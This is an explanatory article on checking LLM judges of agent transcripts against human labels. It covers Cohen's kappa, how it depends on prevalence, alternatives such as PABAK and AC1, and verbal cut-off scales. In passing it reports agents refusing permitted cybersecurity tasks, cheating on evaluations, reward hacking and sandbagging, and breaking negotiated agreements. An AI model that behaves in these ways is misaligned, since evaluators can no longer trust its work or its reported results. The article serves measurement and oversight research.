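# Checking LLM judges of behavioural transcripts against human annotators: what a Cohen's kappa near 0.40 means

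## How a language model labels transcripts and how humans check it

Researchers who study AI agents increasingly use one language model, the judge, to label what another model did. The judge reads a transcript, which is the full record of a system's run or conversation, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. It then assigns labels such as "refused the task" or "broke an agreement". Because judges make mistakes, researchers also label a small sample by hand and measure how well the two sets of labels agree. They usually use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each of them uses the label. For behaviours that take interpretation, kappa is often between 0.3 and 0.5. The conclusions researchers can draw from such a value depend on how the labels were produced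 and what question they are meant to answer.

### Why a machine does the labelling

The most obvious reason to have a language model label transcripts is that there can be too many for people to read. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each task. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or roughly two working years, to read them all once.

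Evaluators read transcripts to learn how a model reached its result, because a pass rate only measures how many tasks it solved. One of the nine models refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by typing an apology into the tool meant for submitting answers. Judged by its pass rate alone, it would have seemed to lack skill. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents that now work for hours or days. Success rates reveal little about how or why a run failed, and the logs that could explain it are long, messy and not written for human readers.

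A text search found the apologies without a judge, because their wording barely varied. Other models gave up in less obvious ways, by declaring the task impossible or handing instructions back to the user. To find these cases, the institute had GPT-4.1 check each message against a list of statements, which cost about £30 per statement for 90 long transcripts. Other evaluators now use similar methods. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used AI-assisted review to find models cheating on its tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The software documentation *running scans*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes ready-made judges for reward hacking (gaming the score), sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) and broken test environments.

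### From transcript to label

The closest thing to an agreed procedure comes from Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. Its contributors work at UK AISI, the US centre, METR, Princeton, RAND, Cambridge and Meridian Labs, a software developer. Their seven steps are:

1. define the purpose of the analysis
2. put the logs into a database
3. explore them, partly by hand
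4. narrow the research question to signals that one could find in a transcript
5. develop the scanner
6. validate it
7. use the results

"Scanner" is their word for any automated detector, from a text search upwards. A scanner built on a language model is a judge.

Most of the decisions that later affect kappa fall in steps four to six. The researcher has to choose a unit to label: a single message or turn, a round of some repeated interaction, or the whole run. A tool timeout is visible in one tool call, but an inconsistency may only show across an entire conversation. However, models tend to overlook things in the middle of long inputs. UK AISI first gave its judge whole transcripts and found that going message by message produced more reliable results. Gao and colleagues also split each run into turns and label short spans within a turn. For refusals, Dubois and colleagues kept the whole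 transcript as the unit, because a model may refuse at first and comply later. The unit also determines what a percentage means, since finding a behaviour in 20% of messages is very different from finding it in 20% of runs.

The next step is to write the codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for what to include and exclude. This usually takes several rounds. Gao and colleagues started from categories in an existing theory of language agents. Six of them then reviewed 565 descriptions of agent behaviour from published papers, revising the categories as they went. Two of them used 30 held-out sentences to find and clarify ambiguous definitions, froze the codebook, and independently coded 20 more sentences. Their kappa was 0.87 for the ten broad actions and 0.72 for the 46 finer ones. A language model using the same codebook reached 0.74 and 0.71 against the primary coder. The coders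 and the model were labelling single sentences about agents, which are much tidier than raw transcripts.

Dubois and colleagues recommend telling the judge explicitly in its prompt that its job is to grade, since judges sometimes start doing the task in the transcript. They also suggest asking for an explanation before the label, requiring a citation of the relevant passage (judges occasionally report content that is not there), and fixing the output format so that software can read it. Anything that changes what counts as an instance of the behaviour belongs in the codebook, not the prompt. Otherwise the human raters and the judge apply different definitions, and comparing their labels becomes meaningless.

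A judge's prompt may reflect one rater's reading of the codebook. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study that used a model to code people's written responses, two raters agreed on a codebook, and one of them then adapted it into the prompt with suggestions from an AI assistant. The judge's labels agreed more closely with that rater's than with the other's. On the random part of the sample, the gap was small (kappa of 0.71 against 0.66) and the confidence intervals overlapped widely, so this is only weak evidence that the prompt carried that rater's reading, though one would expect such an effect.

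### The validation subset

The validation subset is the set of items that both humans and the judge label. The judge's labels are compared with the reference labels, which are the human labels or some combination of them. The reference labels may themselves be wrong.

Dubois and colleagues advise drawing the subset by stratified sampling, so that it covers successes and failures, clear and borderline cases, and every category in the codebook. It should include items that the judge did not flag, so that raters can find what the judge missed. A subset drawn this way is not a random sample, so its share of positive items may differ from the share in the full collection. Raters should ideally be blind to the judge's output and to the result the researcher hopes for.

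How many raters a label needs depends on the label. One careful person can check whether an agent produced valid code, while several should rate whether an output was harmful, to take the examples in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Recent studies have handled this differently:

- In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled a stratified sample of 320 responses with the judge's own codebook. A second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing either set of labels.
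- For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, four experts labelled transcripts without knowing the model, its score or the judge's label. The judge was up against their majority vote.
- The researchers behind *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) ran two separate checks. One tested whether trained people could apply the codebook consistently, and the other compared the final machine labels with labels that humans had confirmed item by item.

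There is no accepted rule for how large the human-labelled subset should be. Dubois and colleagues list this as an open question, and used a quarter of their data in their worked example. On 400 samples, their judge's F1 score for distinguishing refusal from no refusal was 0.998. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect. They considered refusal objective enough for a single researcher to supply the reference labels. Scores are seldom this high for less obvious behaviours. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, part of the documentation for Inspect Scout, the software used in that example, describes a validation set more modestly, as "a rough heuristic" for seeing how changes to a prompt affect results.

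Many researchers call this comparison "calibration", which can be confusing because the word has another meaning in forecasting and machine learning. There, a model is calibrated if its stated probabilities come true at the stated rate, so that things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The studies discussed here mostly call a judge "calibrated" if somebody has compared it with humans, however well or badly it did. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a calibration dataset is a set of items with both a human label and a judge label.

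If the judge's agreement with the human annotators looks acceptable, the researcher runs the judge on the remaining transcripts. Otherwise, the researcher revises the codebook or the prompt and repeats the check. Dubois and colleagues add that researchers should also repeat it when they switch to a different judge model, because models can respond differently to the same codebook.

### Four cells and five quantities

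When a label is either present or absent, the comparison fits in a four-cell table. The counts below come from *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), which tested a judge of safety violations on 1,000 items with known labels.

| | Reference label: present | Reference label: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge label: present | 63 true positives (TP) | 133 false positives (FP) | 196 |
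| Judge label: absent | 20 false negatives (FN) | 784 true negatives (TN) | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Five quantities follow from it:

- Prevalence is the share of items that show the behaviour according to the reference labels: (TP + FN) / total = 83 / 1,000, or 8.3%.
- Judge-label prevalence is the share of items to which the judge gives the label: (TP + FP) / total = 196 / 1,000, or 19.6%.
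- Sensitivity is the share of items with the behaviour that the judge labels as having it: TP / (TP + FN) = 63 / 83, or 0.76.
- Specificity is the share of items without the behaviour that the judge labels as lacking it: TN / (TN + FP) = 784 / 917, or 0.85.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.61.

This judge flags three quarters of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the harmless items, yet it reports violations more than twice as often as they occur. Harmless items are so common that wrongly flagging 15% of them produces more false positives than there are violations. The share of items the judge labels as violations equals the actual share only when it makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives.

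Youden's J measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of item. It is 1 for a judge that makes no errors and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. A judge that flagged a random fifth of all items would have a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.8, which gives a J of 0. Collot and colleagues propose choosing between judges by their J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses J to decide whether to trust an estimate based on judge labels at all. Both treat the reference labels as the truth, as do Lee and colleagues, who explicitly assume that human raters either agree or have some fixed way of settling their differences.

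Cohen's kappa is calculated from the same four cells and corrects for chance agreement. For the table above, kappa is 0.38.

### The negotiation study

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied bargaining between AI agents to find out why pairs of agents fail to coordinate on tasks that each agent could solve alone. A kappa of about 0.40 is central to their study.

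In Yao and colleagues' game, two agents share a limited pool of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each has a budget and three private projects that turn particular mixes of resources into points. In each of four rounds, each agent sends up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases. If their combined demand for any resource exceeds the supply (an "overdraw"), the round is void and both get nothing.

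The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings. Yao and colleagues varied how far the agents' goals conflicted (three levels), whether an agent kept the same partner, and whether the projects changed between rounds. They ran ten games for each pairing in each of the twelve resulting conditions, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

Their main results do not involve a judge at all. Software computes three outcome measures from the agents' purchases:

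- the overdraw rate, the share of rounds in which demand exceeded supply
- allocation efficiency, the agents' joint reward as a fraction of the best possible joint reward
- the optimum rate, the share of rounds in which the pair reached that best possible reward

Overdraws occurred in 15.7% of rounds, from 6.9% where the agents' goals were compatible to 24.7% where they conflicted most. The pair found the joint optimum at least once in 81.7% of games. Simple rules were also enough to measure some behaviour, such as how often a pair repeated its previous purchases.

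Rules could not establish whether an agent had gone back on its word, or whether the two had misunderstood each other. For that Yao and colleagues turned to a judge. An exploratory model first proposed names for patterns it found in the games. The researchers merged these and cut them down to eight labels, five for how the agents coordinated and three for what they said:

- Misaligned mental models: the agents hold incompatible beliefs about the rules, the resources or each other's projects.
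- Agreement abandonment: an agent publicly commits to something and then does otherwise without warning.
- Coordination withdrawal: an agent retreats to a poorer plan because coordinating seems risky.
- Domain specialization: the agents divide up the resources or projects and stick to the division.
- Misalignment recovery: the agents notice a problem and repair their shared understanding.
- Voluntary project disclosure: an agent reveals concrete details of its projects unasked.
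- Fairness appeal: an agent justifies a plan by its fairness.
- Threatening language: an agent uses threats or ultimatums.

The codebook entries are detailed but still leave a lot to the reader's judgement. For agreement abandonment, a statement counts as a commitment if the partner could reasonably have planned around it. "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" counts, while "I might take wood" normally does not. In one round that the judge labelled as abandonment, an agent said it was leaning toward combinations with fiber, then bought nine units of silicon, three of quantum and no fiber.

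Yao and colleagues tried two LLM judges. Each received a complete game, including how each round ended and how efficient it was, and labelled every round. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a general codebook covering all eight labels and was prompted to return true or false values without explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 used a specialist codebook for three labels: coordination withdrawal, misalignment recovery and voluntary project disclosure. The final dataset takes those three labels from Opus and the other five from Gemini.

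Yao and colleagues used 40 held-out rounds from 10 games for the human check. The published table has one column of human labels, and they acknowledge that more annotators would have improved the calibration. The table below gives the results for the round-level labels. Rates are percentages of the 40 rounds, so one round is 2.5 percentage points. The last column shows how often the judge applied each label across all 2,880 rounds.

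| Label | Human rate (%) | Gemini rate (%) | Gemini kappa | Opus rate (%) | Opus kappa | Judge rate, all rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | 40.0 | 37.5 | 0.53 | – | – | 21.4 |
| Agreement abandonment | 20.0 | 22.5 | 0.63 | – | – | 17.1 |
| Coordination withdrawal | 42.5 | 20.0 | 0.40 | 47.5 | 0.70 | 32.6 |
| Domain specialization | 10.0 | 7.5 | 0.53 | – | – | 25.8 |
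| Misalignment recovery | 15.0 | 47.5 | 0.12 | 40.0 | 0.30 | 23.8 |
| Voluntary project disclosure | 50.0 | 67.5 | 0.25 | 72.5 | 0.45 | 55.7 |
| Fairness appeal | 20.0 | 27.5 | 0.66 | – | – | 17.4 |
| Threatening language | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0.79 | – | – | 2.4 |

For the three speech labels, the judges also had to identify which agent was responsible. Yao and colleagues leave attribution out of their headline summary because they consider it a stricter, secondary decision.

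They summarise agreement as a kappa of about 0.40 or higher for every label except misalignment recovery, which has a kappa of 0.30. But with the judges they finally chose, the lowest of the other seven values is 0.45, for voluntary project disclosure. They attribute the weak result for misalignment recovery to the amount of inference required, since the rater has to see both that one agent offered a correction and that the other took it up.

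Yao and colleagues conclude from this that the labels can serve as "calibrated, exploratory process measurements" but not as ground truth about what the agents did. "Process" here means the communication that led to an outcome. The software measures how often pairs fail, and the judge's labels are meant to help explain those failures. The researchers mainly use the labels to compare groups of rounds, for example to see which labels are more common in overdrawn rounds than in the rest. They present the differences as possible targets for future interventions, not as causes.

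## What Cohen's kappa measures and why it depends on prevalence

The safety judge that Collot and colleagues tested agreed with the reference labels on 847 of 1,000 items, but its kappa was only 0.38. Kappa is lower because it measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach if their labels were unrelated. When a behaviour is rare, this chance agreement is already high.

### Calculating kappa

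Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both raters label the same way. For the safety judge, it is (63 + 784) / 1,000 = 0.847.

Expected agreement depends only on how often each rater uses each label. The reference labels mark 8.3% of the items as violations, and the judge marks 19.6%. Suppose somebody shuffled the judge's labels at random among the items. The judge and the reference would then both mark an item as a violation 0.083 × 0.196 = 1.6% of the time, and both would clear it 0.917 × 0.804 = 73.7% of the time. Expected agreement is the sum, about 0.754, so

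κ = (0.847 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.38

"Chance" refers only to this shuffling, so expected agreement does not estimate how many items the raters guessed on. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, show how quickly expected agreement rises when one label dominates. Two independent raters who each say yes half the time will agree on 50% of items. If they each say yes 70% of the time, they will agree on 58%, and at 90% they will agree on 82%.

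A kappa of 0.40 therefore means that the raters got 40% of the way from expected agreement to full agreement, not that 40% of the labels are right. If both raters use the label for half the items, a kappa of 0.40 corresponds to agreement on 70% of the items. The agreement is 89% if both use the label for 10% of the items, and 94% if both use it for 5%. In the negotiation study, Gemini's kappa for coordination withdrawal was 0.40. The published rates fit only one set of counts, in which Gemini and the human annotator agreed on 29 of the 40 rounds, or 72.5%.

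Kappa can reach 1 only if the two raters give each label to the same number of items. The safety judge flagged 196 items, although there were only 83 violations. Even if it had flagged every violation, 113 of its flags would have been wrong, and kappa could not have risen above 0.54.

### Related measures

Studies of LLM judges report several other statistics, some of which are easy to confuse with Cohen's kappa. The table below gives the safety judge's value for each.

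| Measure | How it differs from Cohen's kappa | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | – | 0.38 |
| Percent agreement (exact match) | Leaves out expected agreement | 0.85 |
| Scott's pi | Averages the two raters' label frequencies before calculating expected agreement | 0.36 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Extends Scott's pi to more than two raters | 0.36 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Also pools the label frequencies; allows more raters, missing labels and ordered or numerical scales | 0.36 |
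| Weighted kappa | Treats some disagreements as worse than others; identical to kappa when there are only two labels | 0.38 |
| F1 | Ignores true negatives and expected agreement | 0.45 |
| Matthews correlation | The ordinary correlation between the two sets of labels, coded as 0 and 1 | 0.43 |

Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa differ only in how they calculate expected agreement, as the formulas in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* show. Pi assumes that both raters use the label at the same underlying rate, while kappa allows their rates to differ. The two values are close unless one rater uses the label much more often than the other. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added later (*Weighted kappa*, 1968), is useful for graded labels such as "none", "mild" and "severe", where confusing neighbouring grades is a smaller mistake than confusing the extremes.

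Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time, make their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong labels. Their kappa would be 0.49 with two equally common labels but 0.69 with ten, because they would rarely agree by chance with ten. A kappa for a present-or-absent label is therefore not directly comparable with one for a codebook of ten categories.

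Percent agreement is still commonly reported as the main result for LLM judges, and it can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judge models from nine providers on three public benchmarks. One was MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons in which human experts either chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The models matched the experts' choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. For every model, percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points.

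Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. They put expected agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. A kappa of 0.48 would mean agreement on only about 65% of the comparisons. Their exact-match score leaves out the comparisons that the experts called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them, so the judges probably did badly on the ties. The paper also says, incorrectly, that balanced labels raise expected agreement, which is in fact lowest when all labels are equally common.

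On RewardBench, a benchmark without ties, the average gap was about 10 points. This better shows the effect of the correction for chance alone when two labels are equally common and a judge is usually right.

### How kappa depends on prevalence

Kappa depends on both the judge's accuracy and how often the behaviour occurs, and a short derivation separates the two effects. Let θ be the prevalence of the behaviour, p the proportion of transcripts the judge labels as showing it, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. Youden's J is s + c − 1.

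1. The judge's flags consist of true and false positives, so p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c).
2. Subtracting this from s gives s − p = (1 − θ)(s + c − 1) = (1 − θ)J.
3. Multiplying by θ gives θs − θp = θ(1 − θ)J. Here θs is the share of items that both raters mark as positive, and θp is the share expected by chance. The difference is how far the judge beats chance on positive items.
4. The judge beats chance by the same amount on negative items, because the totals for each rater are fixed. Observed minus expected agreement is therefore 2θ(1 − θ)J.
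5. One minus expected agreement is expected disagreement, which is θ(1 − p) + p(1 − θ).

Dividing the result of step 4 by that of step 5 gives

κ = 2θ(1 − θ)J / [θ(1 − p) + p(1 − θ)]

For the safety judge, θ is 0.083, p is 0.196 and J is 0.614. The numerator is 0.0935 and the denominator is 0.2465, so kappa is again 0.38.

If J is 0, kappa is 0. Kappa also equals J if the behaviour occurs in exactly half of the items, or if the judge applies the label exactly as often as the reference does. Otherwise the two differ. For a behaviour that occurs in less than half of the items, kappa is lower than J if the judge overuses the label and higher than J if the judge underuses it. If two judges have the same J on such a behaviour, the one that flags fewer items has the higher kappa.

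To see the effect of prevalence by itself, take a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, so that J is 0.60, and apply it to collections in which the behaviour is more or less common:

| Prevalence | Judge-label prevalence | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 32% | 80% | 61% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 26% | 80% | 69% | 0.35 |
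| 5% | 23% | 80% | 74% | 0.22 |

In every row, the judge makes mistakes at the same rates and is right about 80% of the items, and only the mix of items changes.

If researchers stratify a validation subset so that half of its items are positive, this judge will have a kappa of 0.60 on the subset. In the full collection, where perhaps 10% of items are positive, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.35. Both values are correct, but the higher one describes only the subset. Sensitivity and specificity transfer better to the full collection, provided the items in the subset are no easier or harder to label than the rest.

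RewardBench is an extreme case of uneven prevalence. Each item is a pair of answers, and the standard way of loading them always puts the better one first, so the correct verdict is always "A". Kappa is then exactly 0 for every judge, however accurate, because the reference uses only one label. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, the kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

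### High agreement with a low kappa

In 1990 the medical researchers Feinstein and Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with two graders and 100 items. Both graders pass 85 items and both fail 5, and each fails another 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of items, but expected agreement is 82%, so kappa is 0.44. If they had both passed 45 and both failed 45, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.80.

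The example seems less paradoxical if we treat the first grader as the reference and count how many of the failures the second grader found. The second grader found 5 of 10 failures in the case with 85 shared passes, and 45 of 50 in the case with 45 shared passes. Agreement is 90% in both cases, but the second grader finds a much larger share of the failures in the balanced one.

Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox concerns raters who use a label at different rates. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains that if two pairs of raters agree equally often, the pair with more similar label frequencies may have the lower kappa. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20 of 100 transcripts. One judge finds 10 of the 20 and wrongly flags another 10. A second judge finds all 20 and wrongly flags another 20. Both are right about 80 transcripts. The first judge flags 20 transcripts, which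 matches the true prevalence, and has a kappa of 0.38. The second flags 40, twice the true number, but has a kappa of 0.55. The second judge is better at distinguishing transcripts that contain the behaviour from those that don't (its J is 0.75 against 0.38), but counting its labels would give a worse estimate of how common the behaviour is.

In a recent validation, an LLM judge agreed with a human on 102 of 105 labels, but kappa was zero. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) studied whether language models choose a sensible approach when asked to write code that predicts, for instance, which children are at risk of harm. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled several features of each response, including whether its explanation accurately described its code. For 105 responses from newer models, the judge labelled every explanation as accurate, while the human author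 found three that were not.

The same judge had a much higher kappa, 0.84, on 90 child-welfare responses from older Anthropic models. It agreed with the author on 86 of them, or 96%, almost the same as the 97% agreement on the newer models. A kappa of 0.84 with 96% agreement implies that roughly one in six of the older models' explanations was inaccurate, which was enough to show that the judge could find inaccuracies.

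Zhang and Coston attribute the kappa of 0 to highly imbalanced labels. They kept the judge after also considering overall agreement, how often it used each label and the kinds of disagreement. Their explanation is correct but incomplete. Three cases are too few to establish that the judge cannot find inaccuracies in the newer models' responses, but the sample contains no evidence that it can, and a kappa of 0 correctly reflects this. Zhang and Coston also count a response as misleading if it claims to predict the intended outcome and either the code fails to do so or the explanation misdescribes the code. If the judge misses inaccurate explanations, it will undercount misleading responses.

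*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) found a similar pattern between LLM judges, without human labels. Three judges decided whether a chatbot had failed on prompts designed to make it fail, and it nearly always had. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11. Khandelwal advises treating a near-zero kappa in this setting as a sign of skewed prevalence, not as proof that the judges are independent. However, one judge passed one response and the others passed three each, and the published figures are possible only if no two judges passed the same response. (The percentages fit 30 responses, although the paper gives 45.) The judges agreed that failures were common, but the figures give no evidence that they agreed about which responses were the exceptions.

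### PABAK and AC1

Some researchers respond to the paradox by replacing kappa with a statistic that stays high when agreement is high, most often PABAK or Gwet's AC1. Both keep the form of Cohen's formula but calculate expected agreement differently.

PABAK stands for "prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa". With two labels, it sets expected agreement to 0.5 whatever the data look like, so

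PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information to percent agreement. For example, 90% agreement always gives a PABAK of 0.80.

AC1 comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, presented it as a more stable alternative to kappa and Scott's pi. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and effectively toss a coin for the others, and that only the coin tosses produce chance agreement. Nobody can observe how often raters toss a coin. Gwet therefore estimates it from how evenly they use the two labels, on the reasoning that an even split may be a sign of guessing. If π is the average of the two raters' label frequencies, then

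AC1 = (observed agreement − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

AC1's expected agreement, 2π(1 − π), is at most 0.5 and falls as a label's prevalence moves away from 50%, while expected agreement in Cohen's formula rises. For the safety judge, kappa is 0.38, PABAK is 0.69 and AC1 is 0.80.

Vach and Gerke point out that 2π(1 − π) is also the rate at which two independent raters with the same label frequency would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and agree on 80%. This is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because the raters never say no to the same item. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. AC1 can also be high when the raters' labels are unrelated. If two raters each flagged a random 5% of items, their AC1 would be about 0.90.

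Researchers evaluating language models also use PABAK and AC1. For *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), Zhao, Wang and Chen had two people check 200 pairs of answers that were meant to be equivalent. The annotators agreed that 183 pairs were equivalent, and they agreed on 92% of pairs overall. The paper reports a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.918 instead of kappa, because kappa is known to drop sharply when labels are skewed. If we treat the labels as either equivalent or not equivalent, these counts give a kappa of at most about 0.10.

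Their choice is defensible because they wanted to know whether the pairs were equivalent, and two people independently saying so for 183 out of 200 is good evidence. They did not need the annotators to agree on which few pairs were exceptions, but researchers looking for a rare behaviour in transcripts do need that kind of agreement, because the exceptions are what they want to find.

A simple test shows how much this matters. Compare the judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 to a silent judge, which never applies the label at all:

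| Prevalence | 0.80 judge: kappa | 0.80 judge: PABAK | 0.80 judge: AC1 | Silent judge: kappa | Silent judge: PABAK | Silent judge: AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At a prevalence of 10% or less, both PABAK and AC1 are higher for the silent judge than for the one that finds four cases out of five. AC1 is already higher for the silent judge at 20%. The silent judge's scores on both measures rise as the behaviour gets rarer. Zhang and Coston's judge flagged no inaccurate explanations in the 105 responses, and its results for that category would give a PABAK of 0.94 and an AC1 of 0.97.

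At a prevalence of 5%, the silent judge agrees with the reference on about 95% of items and the other judge on about 80%. If all mistakes were equally serious and nobody needed the positive cases, the silent judge would be the better choice. But a judge that never applies the label is no use for studying how often a behaviour happens or what accompanies it. A researcher who switched from kappa to AC1 or PABAK because kappa was "too low" could easily miss this failure.

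### Is the dependence on prevalence a defect?

Kappa's critics regard its dependence on prevalence as a flaw. In 1988, *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* discussed how strong this dependence is in epidemiology. Gwet introduced AC1 largely because of the paradoxes. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, helped to popularise AC1. Vach and Gerke report that by 2023 a letter to a medical journal had criticised researchers for still using kappa.

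On the other side, Werner Vach published *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* in 2005. Vach and Gerke argue that any reasonable measure must account for prevalence, because the same agreement rate can be impressive for a common behaviour and very poor for a rare one. They call the pressure to switch to AC1 an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits" of rating rules. They also object to using kappa's verbal grades, such as "moderate", for AC1, since AC1 is usually higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* likewise warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

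Kappa's defenders seem to be right when agreement stays at 90% while a behaviour becomes rarer, because a lower kappa then usually reflects a real loss of ability to find the behaviour, as with Jarmak's two graders. But if sensitivity and specificity stay the same as the behaviour becomes rarer, kappa falls even though the judge is no worse, so the critics seem to be right that it is a poor measure of the judge in that case.

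Even in that case, though, the judge's labels have become less useful. When half of 1,000 items are positive, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 flags 500 items, and 400 of those flags are correct. When 5% are positive, it flags 230, and 40 are correct. The lower kappa reflects this. Kappa is therefore more informative about a judge's labels on a particular collection than about the judge itself, so a researcher comparing judges, or comparing one judge's performance on several behaviours, should look at sensitivity and specificity separately.

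*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings. With two labels, agreement on positives equals F1. The safety judge's agreement is 0.45 on violations and 0.91 on harmless items. On Zhang and Coston's 105 responses, agreement is 0 for inaccurate explanations and 0.99 for accurate ones. These figures make the judge's failure obvious, which neither 97% agreement nor a kappa of 0 does alone.

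The choice of statistic can change which labels look reliable. In the negotiation study, Opus had a kappa of 0.30 for misalignment recovery and 0.45 for voluntary project disclosure. The published rates again fit only one set of counts for each label. Opus found five of the six rounds in which the human annotator saw a recovery, but also flagged 11 of the other 34, which gives a J of 0.51. It found 19 of the 20 rounds with a disclosure and flagged 10 of the other 20, which gives a J of 0.45. By J, Opus was slightly better at recognising recoveries than disclosures. Six recoveries are far too few to be confident about that ranking, but the gap in kappa doesn't show that Opus was worse at recognising recoveries. The gap arises mostly because recoveries were rarer and Opus flagged them more than twice as often as the human did. With 16 flags for six recoveries, Opus could not have reached a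 kappa above 0.42 even if it had found all six.

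## Where the cut-offs around 0.40 come from

Researchers often use a published scale to translate a kappa into a word such as "fair" or "moderate". Each scale assigns the same word to a given kappa regardless of the label's prevalence or how often each rater uses it. Most scales have a boundary at or just above 0.40, but they use different words for the values on either side.

### The scales and their justifications

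One of the most widely used scales comes from a worked example about multiple sclerosis. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed the diagnoses of two neurologists who had sorted the same patient records into four classes, from "certain" to "doubtful or unlikely". The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 33 of 69 in New Orleans, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. To name such values consistently, Landis and Koch called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Both kappas therefore count as "fair", although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each city. Landis and Koch described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example.

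According to the textbook *Wonders of Biostatistics* (2012), the statistician Joseph Fleiss called kappa values below 0.40 poor, values of 0.75 or more excellent, and values in between "fair to good".

Domenic Cicchetti divided Fleiss's middle band in a scale he published with Sara Sparrow in 1981. On this scale, a kappa below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and anything higher is excellent. When a critic called these values arbitrary, Cicchetti replied in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993) that other biostatisticians, including Landis and Koch, recommended similar guidelines. This is a weak defence, since Landis and Koch had called their own divisions arbitrary. He also argued that the scale fits the kappas that researchers report for clinical signs and symptoms, which rarely exceed 0.70. But the usual level of agreement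 between raters doesn't establish what level is needed.

McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, considers these scales too lenient for health research. (The article credits Landis and Koch's scale to Cohen.) On McHugh's scale, 0.21 to 0.39 is "minimal", 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak", and "moderate" starts at 0.60. McHugh treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate, arguing that since squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, squaring kappa should give the share of the data that is reliable. A kappa of 0.40 would then mean that only 16% of the labels are reliable.

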